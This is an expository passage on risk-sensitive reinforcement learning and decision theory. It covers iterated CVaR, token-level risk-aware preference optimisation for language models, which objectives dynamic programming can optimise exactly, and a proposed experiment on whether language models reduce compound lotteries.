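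*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends iterated CVaR where catastrophic states are unacceptable, as in planning medical treatment or flying an unmanned helicopter. Here a stage is one step of the decision process, often a clock step chosen by an engineer. Because CVaR is first-order risk averse, cutting the step to a quarter of its length doubles the total risk penalty if continuous random disturbances affect the helicopter. An engineer who changes the control rate would therefore also need to readjust the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over.

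Stages can be even finer in language models, which write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model on human preferences while limiting its drift from an earlier reference model. Their method applies a risk measure at every token, whereas previous risk-aware methods evaluated whole responses. In experiments on three public datasets, it gave a better balance between performance and drift.

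A token is a convenient stage for training but an arbitrary one for a preference, because a model that splits the same sentence into different tokens would face a different sequence of risks. The uncertainty also comes from the model's own choice of words, not from new information about the world. And although the method shapes what a model writes, it does not show that the trained model has any recursive preferences.

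### What dynamic programming can optimise exactly

Zhang and colleagues note that nested measures are not law-invariant, so two policies with the same distribution of returns can receive different values. Nested measures therefore violate reduction. Many engineers would rather keep reduction and judge a policy only by its distribution of returns, but then folding back works for very few objectives.

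Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the only continuous objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly are the average return and exponential utilities,

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)],

where R is the return and λ sets the attitude to risk, together with objectives that rank returns in the same way. The theorem covers problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The proof shows that the objective must satisfy independence. It must also have a translation property: adding the same amount to every return does not reverse the ranking.

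Independence follows from three conditions, as in Karni and Schmeidler's theorem. A program that folds back ignores branches it can no longer reach, its objective reduces compound lotteries, and its later choices must match the best initial plan for the solution to be exactly optimal.

The translation property matters because the program keeps no record of the rewards it has already collected. The square-root agent prefers 40 for sure to an even chance of 100. If it has already earned 1000, it prefers the gamble, which then has an expected utility of 32.4, compared with 32.2 for the sure 40. Although the agent maximises expected utility, folding back without a record of past rewards would give it the wrong choice.

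Distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns, does not enlarge the set of objectives that a program can optimise in this way. With discounting, even exponential utility fails the translation test. A program can compensate by changing its attitude to risk at each step, but its best policy then depends on the time step. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, a 2026 paper on discounted problems, instead looks for the best policy that does not change over time, and finds no earlier dynamic-programming work on that problem.

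A program can optimise more objectives if it stores more information. In the Allais tree, the static CVaR of taking the 3000 is 3000 minus 1/0.9 times the average shortfall below 3000, or 500. If the program stores 3000 as its target and minimises the average shortfall, it takes the 3000 when the first draw succeeds, because the 3000 leaves no shortfall and the gamble would leave an average of 600. The program is now resolute, since it keeps its plan by following a target set at the start.

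Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, generalise this approach by adding a statistic of past rewards to the program's state, and use it to maximise CVaR among other objectives. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) goes further and treats whole distributions as states. Marthe and colleagues note that algorithms that track past rewards need much more computation. An engineer therefore faces the same choice as the agents in McClennen's tree, between a nested objective, which is easy to fold back but depends on the stages, and an objective on the total return, which does not depend on the stages but usually requires memory.

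### Do language models reduce compound lotteries?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, but not reduction. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a related question, in which a model has received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In final amounts, the choice is between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. But the initial gift is certain, so the question does not involve a compound lottery. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also well behind current ones.

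Answers to such questions are weak evidence of preferences. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT and Qwen accepted different lotteries depending on which experimental results or scientific papers the researchers showed them. A model may also recognise Allais's numbers from its training data.

Asking a model to price a described compound lottery would be a particularly poor test. A current model can easily multiply 25% by 80%, so equal prices might show only that it did the arithmetic. The description also arrives in a single prompt, so there are no stages for the model to experience. In a better experiment, a model would work as an agent for a reward, with unfamiliar numbers, and choose whether to receive the results of two draws together or in separate messages. If it repeatedly gave up reward to receive them together, when the early result was of no use to it, its behaviour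 would violate reduction. The experimenters could then vary the clock, the messages and the points at which the model acts, one at a time, to find which the model treats as stages.
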